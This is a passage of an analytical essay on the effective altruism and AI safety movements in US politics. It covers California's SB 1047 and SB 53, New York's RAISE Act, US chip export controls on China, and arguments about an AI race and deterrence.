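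### The charge of oligarchy

*The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), an article in the left-wing magazine The New Republic, argues more harshly that Silicon Valley's elite embraced EA because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. The article appeared during a public fight between the movement and the Trump administration, but having a common enemy had not made the left more sympathetic to EA.

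Most recruits do not say they want an oligarchy. Most respondents to the EA Survey are left-leaning, and far more LessWrong users want power dispersed than centralised. The movement's defenders have a weaker case with rationalists, whose average support for higher taxes had fallen slightly below neutral by 2022.

These answers do not refute the charge, because it is about EA's rich patrons, and a cynical donor can benefit from a movement whose members are sincere. Sam Bankman-Fried, who stole customers' money while promising to give his fortune away, fits the charge fairly well. Moskovitz and Tuna fit it badly, since they have spent years giving their money away, much of it to global health. Silicon Valley's elite as a whole also did not go "all in" on EA, and some of its richest members, such as Mark Zuckerberg, oppose the slowdown that much of the AI safety field wants. A fairer criticism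 is that effective altruists encourage rich people to give well but seldom question whether anyone should be that rich.

### Which explanation fits

Horizon placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, by the Washington Examiner's count, which suggests that shared politics was not the main source of access. Politics probably mattered more in the executive branch, where presidents prefer to appoint people who broadly share their outlook. Moskovitz was a major Democratic donor who had pledged $20 million to help defeat Donald Trump in 2016. But being left of centre cannot explain why the White House listened to Matheny in particular, since thousands of other experts in Washington were left of centre too. Trump rescinded Biden's AI executive order soon after he returned to office, and by February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute was facing heavy job cuts,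 according to Fortune (2025).

Expertise explains more of that access. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a sympathetic evaluation for donors, notes that less than 1% of new AI PhDs enter government. It quotes Cruz himself saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. Nevo pointed out that effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI security, so an official who wanted advice on it was likely to meet some of them.

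Money helps explain why the experts were there. Other rich donors gained similar access without help from EA. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how the philanthropic initiative of Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google with large AI investments, indirectly paid staff in Biden's science office. Open Philanthropy differed from these donors because it had paid for AI policy research for years before ChatGPT made the subject urgent. By the time officials needed advice, it had already funded many of the people who could give it.

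Shared left-of-centre views therefore made it easier for a Democratic administration to bring in these experts, but they were not the main reason it wanted them. Those views and the billionaires' donations to Democrats did little to reassure critics on the left, who objected to billionaires choosing which dangers the government heard about.

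## Regulation: California's SB 1047

In Washington, recruits mostly advised the people who wrote the rules, but in California in 2024, a group with close ties to those recruits helped write Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophes, and several prominent rationalists who usually distrust regulators came to support it. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it a month later.

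### The sponsors

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco known for his pro-housing laws, introduced the bill in February 2024. He had been going to salons where young researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, Scott Alexander recalls that someone also asked his ex-girlfriend to explain AI risk to Wiener, and that she worked out her pitch in the car on the way to his office.

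In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that promote it and often help draft it. SB 1047 had three, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a nonprofit run by Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher who also advises Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, a hostile article, Hendrycks was the bill's intellectual driving force, and groups like his drew most of their people and money from EA. Alexander, who supported the bill, more or less agrees about the ties, since he jokes that another sponsor "isn't part of our conspiracy".

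That sponsor was Economic Security California Action, a progressive nonprofit. It wanted CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who cannot afford to train large models. Alexander assumes that someone made a deal to combine the two wish lists. The third sponsor, Encode Justice, was a youth organisation founded by teenagers.

### What developers would have had to do

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a model as "covered" if training it took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on extra data) took on the same duties if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the operation thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, so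 it could exempt more models but could not extend the bill to cheaper ones.

The duties concerned "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable severity. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

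Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut down every copy under its control, and publish a safety plan with any sensitive parts redacted. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records that let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. It then had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The bill also protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

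California's Attorney General would have enforced the bill. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. In other cases, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order the developer to comply.

Meta's largest Llama 3 model is a useful test of the thresholds. Mowshowitz, in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, estimated in May 2024 that no model then on the market had used 10²⁶ operations, but thought this one, which Meta had not yet released, might. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each of a model's weights and each token (a word or fragment of a word) of training text. The model had about 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

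6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵

That is a little over a third of the threshold, so the bill would not have covered the model, whatever it cost.

Suppose a successor took 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, on chips that each do 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour and rent for $2 an hour. Training would take 100 million chip-hours and cost $200 million, so the bill would cover it. If the rental price halved, training would cost exactly $100 million and the bill would no longer apply. As computing got cheaper, the dollar threshold would have exempted larger and larger models.

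### How the bill became lighter

Wiener's first version was much stricter. It also covered any model that performed about as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations, regardless of cost. Before training a model, a developer would have had to either rule out dangerous capabilities and certify this under penalty of perjury, or accept tight controls on the model. A new Frontier Model Division would have set standards and charged developers fees.

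The largest changes to the bill came in August, and Anthropic had asked for many of them. In July Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill but would if legislators made all of its proposed changes. It objected most to "pre-harm enforcement", under which the state could fine a company for an inadequate safety plan even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what an adequate plan looked like. Its own plan was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities in it when first applying it to a product.

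Anthropic wanted companies to write their own safety plans, with penalties for failing to publish one or lying about it. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability. Anthropic thought this should appeal to honest sceptics, who could skip precautions against risks they didn't believe in but would share liability if they turned out to be wrong.

According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division, the perjury clause and fines for violations that caused neither harm nor imminent danger. Developers no longer had to give "reasonable assurance" of safety, only to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. But Wiener kept the identity checks and the 72-hour deadline, both of which Anthropic had opposed.

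On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Alexander counts this as support, but it was weak support, since Anthropic never asked Newsom to sign.

### Companies, investors and Democrats

OpenAI argued that AI regulation should be left to the federal government and that SB 1047 created an uncertain legal environment, ThePrint reported. Meta warned that the bill would make California a bad place to develop AI, and Google also raised concerns. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz each joined with hundreds of start-ups to send an open letter against the bill, according to From the New World, a site that campaigned against it.

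OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, so it was hard to believe the many opponents who had called it a plot by big AI companies to shut out competitors. Suspecting Anthropic alone is more reasonable. The company already had a safety plan and described the burden as manageable, so a law that made its rivals write one would have added little to its own work.

Musk backed the bill. His endorsement excited Alexander most, because opponents had portrayed supporters as "nanny-state Democrats" and nobody could say that of Musk. Musk may have backed it because he had worried about AI for years, because Hendrycks advised him, or because he owned a company that competed with OpenAI.

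Democrats disagreed about the bill. They controlled both chambers of the California legislature, which passed it by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly (Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047*) and 30 to 9 in the Senate (BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*). But Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, opposed it, as did House Science Committee Democrats (2024), who wrote after the August changes that it still had "substantial problems". Alexander suggests possible reasons for Pelosi's opposition: tech investors among her donors, AI stocks in her portfolio, and a wish to weaken Wiener, who ran for her seat in 2026. He offers the last two only as conspiratorial guesses.

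After opponents of the bill released a poll with loaded wording, people from both sides of the debate agreed on a fairer question. When polled with that question, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%, with strong support from Democrats and Republicans.

### The libertarian case for the bill

Alexander was at first suspicious of the bill, and wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* that if California's senate declared that the sky was blue, "I would start considering whether it might be green". He changed his mind after reading Mowshowitz's analysis. The bill was about weapons of mass destruction and attacks on the power grid, not deepfakes or offensive jokes, and most leading companies already ran tests similar to those it required. He guessed that testing would add less than 1% to the cost of training a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

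Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* (2024) notes that the debate involved many "hardcore libertarians", including some who supported the bill. Mowshowitz thought a principled libertarian should oppose the bill unless the risks were "so exceptional as to overcome" a general objection to regulation, and he thought they were.

Libertarians usually prefer lawsuits to regulators, because a company that must pay for the damage it does has a reason to be careful. This incentive fails when the damage is more than the company can pay, and Mowshowitz complained that a careless developer risked bankruptcy at worst while everyone else risked death. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $500 million, so it would not pay $1 billion for a precaution that eliminated the risk. An exception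 for catastrophes therefore follows from libertarians' own reasoning about liability.

The bill's exception was wider than this argument supports. The same company could pay for $500 million of damage in full, so ordinary lawsuits would give it a reason to prevent that damage. Mowshowitz himself observed that a botched software update from the security firm CrowdStrike in July 2024 seemed to have done more damage than that. A supporter could answer that tests measure what a model can do, not how much damage it will eventually cause, and that a model able to cause $500 million of damage could perhaps cause far more. That is plausible for cyberattacks, but it is a practical reason for a low threshold and has little to do with extinction.

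The supporters also applied the exception fairly consistently. Mowshowitz welcomed the removal of a clause that would have required uniform prices for computing power. He opposed AB 3211, another California bill that year meant to combat deepfakes, and thought it would do far more harm than SB 1047. Someone who had merely invented an excuse to regulate AI would probably have liked both the pricing clause and AB 3211.

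The bill's defenders had a weaker answer to the worry that regulators expand their powers over time. One LessWrong reader feared that California would use the clause on "other grave harms" against misinformation. Mowshowitz offered to bet that courts would follow the text, but the reader would bet only that the state's non-binding safety guidance would extend to such topics. Alexander raised a similar problem, citing an argument that courts had gradually stretched the Civil Rights Act well beyond its original intent. He replied mainly that SB 1047 was better written than most laws, which is little evidence of how officials would read it in 20 years.

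### The free-market case against it

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who became the bill's best-known free-market critic, attacked the first version in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, a post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He argued that no developer could rule out misuse of a general-purpose tool, any more than Apple could guarantee that nobody would commit a crime with a MacBook. To demonstrate, he asked GPT-4 to write an email from an imaginary IT director at a wastewater plant to employees about resetting their passwords. GPT-4 produced a polished email that a hacker could have sent with a malicious link, and it had no way to detect that the request was dishonest.

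Anthropic used almost the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. It agreed that courts should not blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's use of its laptop, since the maker cannot prevent the misuse. But it argued that a developer can train an AI system to refuse, and so owes the public some effort to do that. Ball's email shows that refusals will not prevent all misuse. This objection is stronger against the first version of the bill than the final one, which required developers only to take reasonable care and held them responsible only if their model contributed materially to the harm.

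Ball also wrote that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models", meaning models that anyone may download and modify. The shutdown rule, which some critics cited, applied only to copies that the developer controlled. The more serious difficulty is that users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. Releasing models openly might therefore have become illegal once they could help to build weapons. Alexander accepted this and thought it sounded good. Free-market groups replied in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* that AI safety research itself depends on open models.

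The August amendments dealt with much of what Ball had complained about, but he still opposed the bill. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, he disputed that it was "light touch", since it would have created an auditing industry, a body to oversee the auditors, and identity checks that hardly anyone had debated. Mowshowitz, assessing the same text, compared the bill's costs with the price of training a frontier model, whereas Ball focused on the new powers it would have given the state.

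### Newsom's veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He added that it ignored whether anyone was using a model for critical decisions or with sensitive data, so it could give the public "a false sense of security".

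Alexander found this absurd and doubted that anyone opposed the bill because it left small models alone. He is probably right that few did, but regulating AI according to how people use it is a common position. The European Union's AI Act takes this approach, as does, roughly, Biden's AI Bill of Rights. Ball, who welcomed the veto, especially feared such rules because businesses might have to file paperwork for every new use of AI. So if Newsom meant what he wrote, free-market critics had little reason to be reassured.

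Newsom may also have had other reasons for the veto. CSET reported that observers credited lobbying by technology and venture capital firms, and pressure from California members of Congress. Alexander's anonymous sources pointed to Ron Conway, an investor who apparently lobbied against the bill and had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021, though nobody has shown that this decided the matter.

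Alexander also looked at share prices to see whether the bill would have crippled the industry. After the veto, the shares of Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, no more than the market. Bettors had given the bill a 33% chance of becoming law, so the veto should have restored about a third of any value the companies would have lost under it. If the bill would have cut their value by 3%, the veto would have added 1%, which is easy to miss in a normal day's trading. The result is evidence against predictions that the bill would ruin the industry, but it cannot rule out a moderate cost.

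### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced a group of experts to advise on AI rules. According to Encode AI (2025), formerly Encode Justice, the group's recommendations shaped Wiener's next bill, SB 53. Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill, and Anthropic supported it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Office of the Governor of California praised its "commonsense guardrails" in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

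| | SB 1047, early versions | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Unsafe models | Rule out dangers before training, or accept tight controls | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety plan and test results; no ban on release |
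| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division | Existing agency, new board and yearly outside audits | Incident reports to the state's emergency office; no audits |
| Penalties | Fines possible before any harm | Up to 10% of computing cost, 30% for repeats, after harm or imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |

Late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The same amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, a change Anthropic had asked for in 2024. Developers now have 15 days to report most incidents, which Anthropic had also requested.

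However, SB 53 omits what Anthropic had called "the core of the proposal", liability for a catastrophe that a poor safety plan helped to cause. In its letter to Newsom, Anthropic had warned that a law based on transparency alone would let companies publish very weak plans and face nothing worse than public disapproval. SB 53 is close to such a law, although people can still sue for negligence, and a published plan might help them in court.

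New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became weaker in a similar way. The version passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to changes that brought it close to SB 53. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an oversight office within its financial regulator.

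SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the amended RAISE Act was due to follow in January 2027. Both have faced the threat of federal attempts to override state AI laws.

### What shaped the design

The computing threshold was mostly a technical choice. Ball thought the 10²⁶ figure came from Biden's executive order. Mowshowitz defended it, arguing that developers can easily make a model fail any particular capability test but can't easily disguise how much computing power they used, which roughly indicates which models are worth testing. Newsom's stated objection to the threshold was also technical.

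The bill was light mostly because of bargaining. The $100 million minimum reassured start-ups, and after Anthropic's letter the bill was amended to drop the new regulator and limit fines before harm occurred. The bill had begun with a new agency, perjury provisions and price rules, which libertarian recruits would probably not have chosen on instinct. Their instincts did make some concessions easier to accept. Mowshowitz called many of the changes "strict improvements", though he found it "rather scary" that large fines would now come only after harm or when danger was imminent.

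Libertarian sympathies do not explain who supported the bill. Alexander and Ball both distrust state power, and Ball described the AI safety movement as "skeptical of massive state interventions in the economy". Alexander supported the bill and Ball opposed it because they disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was and whether this law would prevent one. A progressive nonprofit and a Hollywood actors' union also supported it, and after the veto Alexander was willing to consider working with socialists again.

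Left-leaning and libertarian members of the AI safety community do not seem to have split over the bill. Their agreement may look more complete than it was, however. Support for the bill became a "litmus test" for belonging to the community, as the law professor Kevin Frazier put it on Lawfare's podcast, so people who didn't support it may no longer have been counted as members.

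## China: cosmopolitan values and national-security arguments

During the fight over SB 1047, a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". This was awkward for the bill's supporters, because people in their own field had cited the Chinese threat in Washington for years, mainly to argue for keeping advanced chips out of China. One might not expect that argument from a movement that gives foreigners' lives equal weight.

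### Cosmopolitan values and the defence budget

EA grew largely out of efforts to persuade people in rich countries to help strangers in poor ones, so its values tend to be cosmopolitan. Rationalists' values do too, at least in their steady support for open immigration. But cosmopolitans can disagree about what to do about China. One could oppose an arms race because it endangers everyone, while another could want China to lose the race because a dictatorship with superhuman AI would oppress Chinese people too.

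Surveys of effective altruists or rationalists seldom ask about foreign policy. Around 2020, one effective altruist ran an informal survey that did, collecting ten answers through the EA Forum and six from a Twitter group chat, and adding their own. Of the 17 respondents, eight (47%) strongly favoured cutting the US defence budget and five (29%) strongly opposed doing so. The five may include the organiser, who opposed cuts. The respondents were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the 95% confidence intervals would be 26% to 69% and 13% to 53%, so the survey cannot show which view is more common.

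The survey is more useful as a hint that effective altruists disagree about military power. Defence and the minimum wage were the only two issues on which respondents' views were sharply opposed or widely scattered. But a person can want to keep the defence budget without being a China hawk, meaning someone who treats China mainly as a rival to outcompete or contain.

Many AI researchers outside EA were also reluctant to see AI as a contest with China. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in 2019 and asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage various AI problems. Reducing the risks of US-China competition came last, at 1.77 on a scale from 0 to 3, while the American public gave it 2.52. Researchers working in the United States also trusted the US military much less than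 the public did. The low score may partly reflect the wording, since someone could take the competition seriously but doubt that anyone could manage it. Still, AI safety researchers who dislike the idea of a race may have picked that up from their profession as much as from EA.

### The Center for Security and Emerging Technology

The movement's most important investment in national-security policy began as an attempt to make officials focus less on technological superiority. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) explains a grant of $55 million over five years to launch CSET, Jason Matheny's think tank. Technological superiority does nothing to prevent accidents or arms races, and Open Philanthropy feared that pursuing it single-mindedly could make those dangers much worse.

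CSET's founders were mostly national-security specialists. One had been a senior CIA analyst of Chinese science and technology. Helen Toner, who came from Open Philanthropy, had lived in Beijing to study Chinese AI. After further grants, CSET reported more than 50 full-time staff and over 120 publications.

Its researchers soon recommended ways to preserve an American lead. According to WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, a February 2020 report co-written by Tarun Chhabra urged the United States and its allies to coordinate their exports of leading AI chips to China. In April, Saif Khan and a co-author proposed restricting chipmaking equipment to keep China reliant on democracies for the best chips. In August, Ben Buchanan wrote that time was running out to limit China's access to computing power. All three men, like Matheny, then worked on AI policy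 in the Biden White House.

Former officials gave WIRED different reasons for what they did there. Some feared that China would be first to build AGI, a system at least as capable as humans at every kind of intellectual work. Others worried about automated hacking and AI-designed bioweapons, or about reports that a Chinese supercomputer was helping to develop hypersonic missiles. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in chips. The earlier policy was to stay a generation or two ahead.

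EA money therefore paid for much of the early thinking behind the controls and paid the salaries of several of the people who later worked on them. But the controls might have happened without it. The first Trump administration had already restricted sales to Huawei and to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, without relying on any theory about AGI. A congressional commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, on which Matheny sat, also called for tighter controls. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, thought military planners would want China to lag behind whether or not AI was about to make a sudden leap.

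### What the chip controls restrict

CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes the October 2022 rules as four connected restrictions. China could no longer buy the best AI chips, use American software to design its own, buy the machines needed to manufacture them, or import American parts to build such machines. Each restriction blocked a way around another. If Washington had banned only chip sales, Chinese buyers would have spent their money on Chinese chips, helping local firms catch up with Nvidia.

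The chip rule covered products that could both perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition exempted games consoles, whose chips do not need to work together by the thousand. Chips just under either limit were legal, and Nvidia soon used this loophole to design one for China. The Biden administration tightened the rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024.

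The US government also claimed authority over foreign products made with American technology. A Taiwanese factory that made a restricted chip for a Chinese designer could lose access to the American machines it depended on. The rules applied to all of China because the Chinese government gives its armed forces access to commercial technology, and because an earlier ban on selling Intel processors to Chinese military laboratories had failed when shell companies bought them instead.

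The chip controls appealed to AI safety advocates for reasons that had little to do with military uses. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, so a government can slow a rival's progress without its consent by restricting the supply. Officials can also count chips, unlike ideas or code. A system for tracking chips could therefore help to enforce a treaty later, even though its first purpose is to hold one country back.

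The policy has changed direction several times since then. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describe the later steps. BIS is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden's AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controls on some model weights |
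| May 2025 | Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the rule |
| 2025 | Trump restricts Nvidia's H20 chip, then agrees to license sales in return for a share of the revenue |
| January 2026 | Officials start to judge sales to China of chips such as the H200 case by case instead of presuming denial |
| November 2026 | New rule covers remote access and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

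The November rule deals with Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries instead of importing them. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them, less than 1% of the number used to train a frontier model in 2025. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for many chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of fears that buyers there will pass chips on to China.

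People still disagree about whether the controls work. The technology-policy think tank ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) calls them a failure "since day one" and argues that shutting American firms out of the Chinese market hurts the United States more than it helps. Chris McGuire, who helped make the policy under Biden and so is defending his own work, argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that the controls are working and that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, called holding China back "a fool's errand" and the controls mere "speed bumps". Controls that only slow China down could still satisfy a safety advocate who wants an extra year, though they would be useless to someone who wants permanent superiority.

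Once the United States imposed the controls, it also could no longer threaten to cut off the chips as a bargaining tool, although it could offer to restore them. When the first controls appeared, the Carnegie Endowment (2022) described a long debate over whether to damage China's capabilities immediately or preserve American leverage for later.

### The case for getting there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked for Bankman-Fried's philanthropic fund and then for OpenAI, made the best-known case for an American lead in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought that AI could plausibly do the work of AI researchers by 2027. Millions of copies might then make a decade of progress in a year or less and produce superintelligence. In his view, superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons, so a lead of a few months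 could determine who controlled the world.

Aschenbrenner expected China's government to recognise the importance of superintelligence and compete hard for it, first by stealing American secrets. He thought American companies guarded these so badly that they were in effect giving them to Beijing. His remedies included military-grade security, a vast build-out of data centres and power plants in the United States and allied countries, and eventually a government-led project. Safety was one reason he wanted a long lead, because a country two years ahead could spend some of that time on alignment, while one only two months ahead could not. Once its victory was certain, he thought, the United States should offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for rules against the spread of superintelligence.

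Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that Aschenbrenner then started a hedge fund, now worth over $1.5 billion, that invests mostly in energy, chips and data centres. His investments suggest he believes his forecasts about AI. They are weaker evidence of what he believes about China, since data centres would gain value from rapid AI progress whoever the rival was.

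In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei proposed an "entente", an alliance of democracies that would secure their supply of chips, improve their AI quickly and deny rivals the means to do the same. The alliance would use AI to gain military superiority and offer AI's economic benefits to countries that joined, until holdouts found it better to stop competing with democracies. He credited the idea to a draft by a RAND researcher. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), written after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model, he argued that well-enforced export controls could decide whether China matched the United States. He added that even a temporary lead might become lasting if AI systems help to build better ones.

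Amodei's plan would give China's leaders a choice between political defeat and military inferiority. If they expected the plan to succeed, they would have good reason to race harder, steal the technology or attack before the democracies pulled ahead.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, starts from this danger and opposes a crash American programme to build superhuman AI. It warns that a bid for exclusive control of superintelligence could provoke fierce retaliation from China, perhaps a cyberattack, according to TechCrunch's *Eric Schmidt argues against a Manhattan Project for AGI*.

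*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff it calls "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals can spy on the project, corrupt its training runs, disable its data centres by hacking or, as a last resort, bomb them. The threat of such attacks is meant to deter every state from trying. The paper also proposes keeping chips and model weights away from terrorists and making more chips in the United States. Under this strategy, the United States would still compete with China but would not try to monopolise superintelligence.

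The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone would notice. Here a state has to strike before its rival succeeds, so it must judge from outside how close the rival is. If progress comes from better algorithms rather than bigger data centres, spies may miss it. A government that fears being too late might attack a harmless project, and the victim might retaliate. Supporters can answer that powerful states would be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, and that agreeing on limits in advance would make mistakes less likely.

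Two of the three authors had previously stressed the need to win. Schmidt had chaired the commission that called for tighter controls, and in January 2025, less than two months before the paper, Wang told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". The two positions are compatible, since a country can want to stay ahead without wanting a monopoly. But a reader of the advertisement alone would not have guessed that Wang considered an all-out bid for victory dangerous.

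### A verified halt, and talks with Chinese scientists

The halt that MIRI wants would bind both the United States and China. The kind of treaty it proposes would require them and other countries to ban the largest training runs, gather AI chips in declared data centres and let inspectors check what the chips were doing. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. His plan, like Hendrycks's, therefore depends on the threat of force, but the threat would back an agreement that applied equally to everyone.

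China might refuse to sign a treaty or hide some of its chips. Restricting research would be even harder than restricting chips, because developing a better algorithm doesn't require a large facility. MIRI's supporters can reply that a treaty could work without detecting every violation if frontier training still needs enormous, power-hungry facilities. They also think a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill Chinese and Americans alike, so both governments have a selfish reason to comply. Someone who thinks alignment is likely to succeed will find that argument much weaker.

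Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Western and Chinese scientists to test how much they agree on. The Western participants include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the Chinese ones include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants endorsed several red lines. They agreed, for example, that no AI system should help people build weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without human approval. Their statements are not binding, but they make it harder to argue that Chinese experts do not share these fears.

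Such contacts can expose American politicians to criticism. Transformer reports that when Senator Bernie Sanders discussed AI with two Chinese scientists at a Capitol Hill event in 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

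Within months Bessent was leading talks with China himself. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reported a proposal for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) found experts hopeful about cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite deep mistrust. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported that by November the countries had set up a dialogue in which they could also compare ways of testing models before release. The dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

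Days after Bessent described the dialogue, the administration released its rule on remote access to chips. BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The administration evidently believes it can restrict China's computing power while discussing safety with China.

### Is China racing?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, said that China was racing towards AGI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* found no evidence of this in the commission's 793-page report. The report mentioned AGI only a few times, always when recommending that the United States build it. It also confused ChatGPT with the models behind it and called OpenAI a model.

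The commissioners defended their position without supplying the missing evidence. Michael Kuiken told Axios (*US-China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025) that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that the United States had to get there first. That could be a good reason to build AGI even if China had no special programme, but it is a different claim from Helberg's.

Such claims date back to at least 2017. Transformer recounts that Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

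China's published plans look more like industrial policy. Its 2017 strategy set a goal of world leadership in AI by 2030, but Obsolete found that its target for the industry's size was close to ordinary market forecasts. According to Transformer, China's main AI plan, "AI+", does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan released in March 2026 includes only a promise to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a state-led AGI project would require.

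Transformer is not a disinterested observer, since it discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also launched CSET. But Coefficient Giving has paid both for research that led to the controls and for journalism that attacks the narrative of a race, which is evidence against the idea that it imposes a single position on China.

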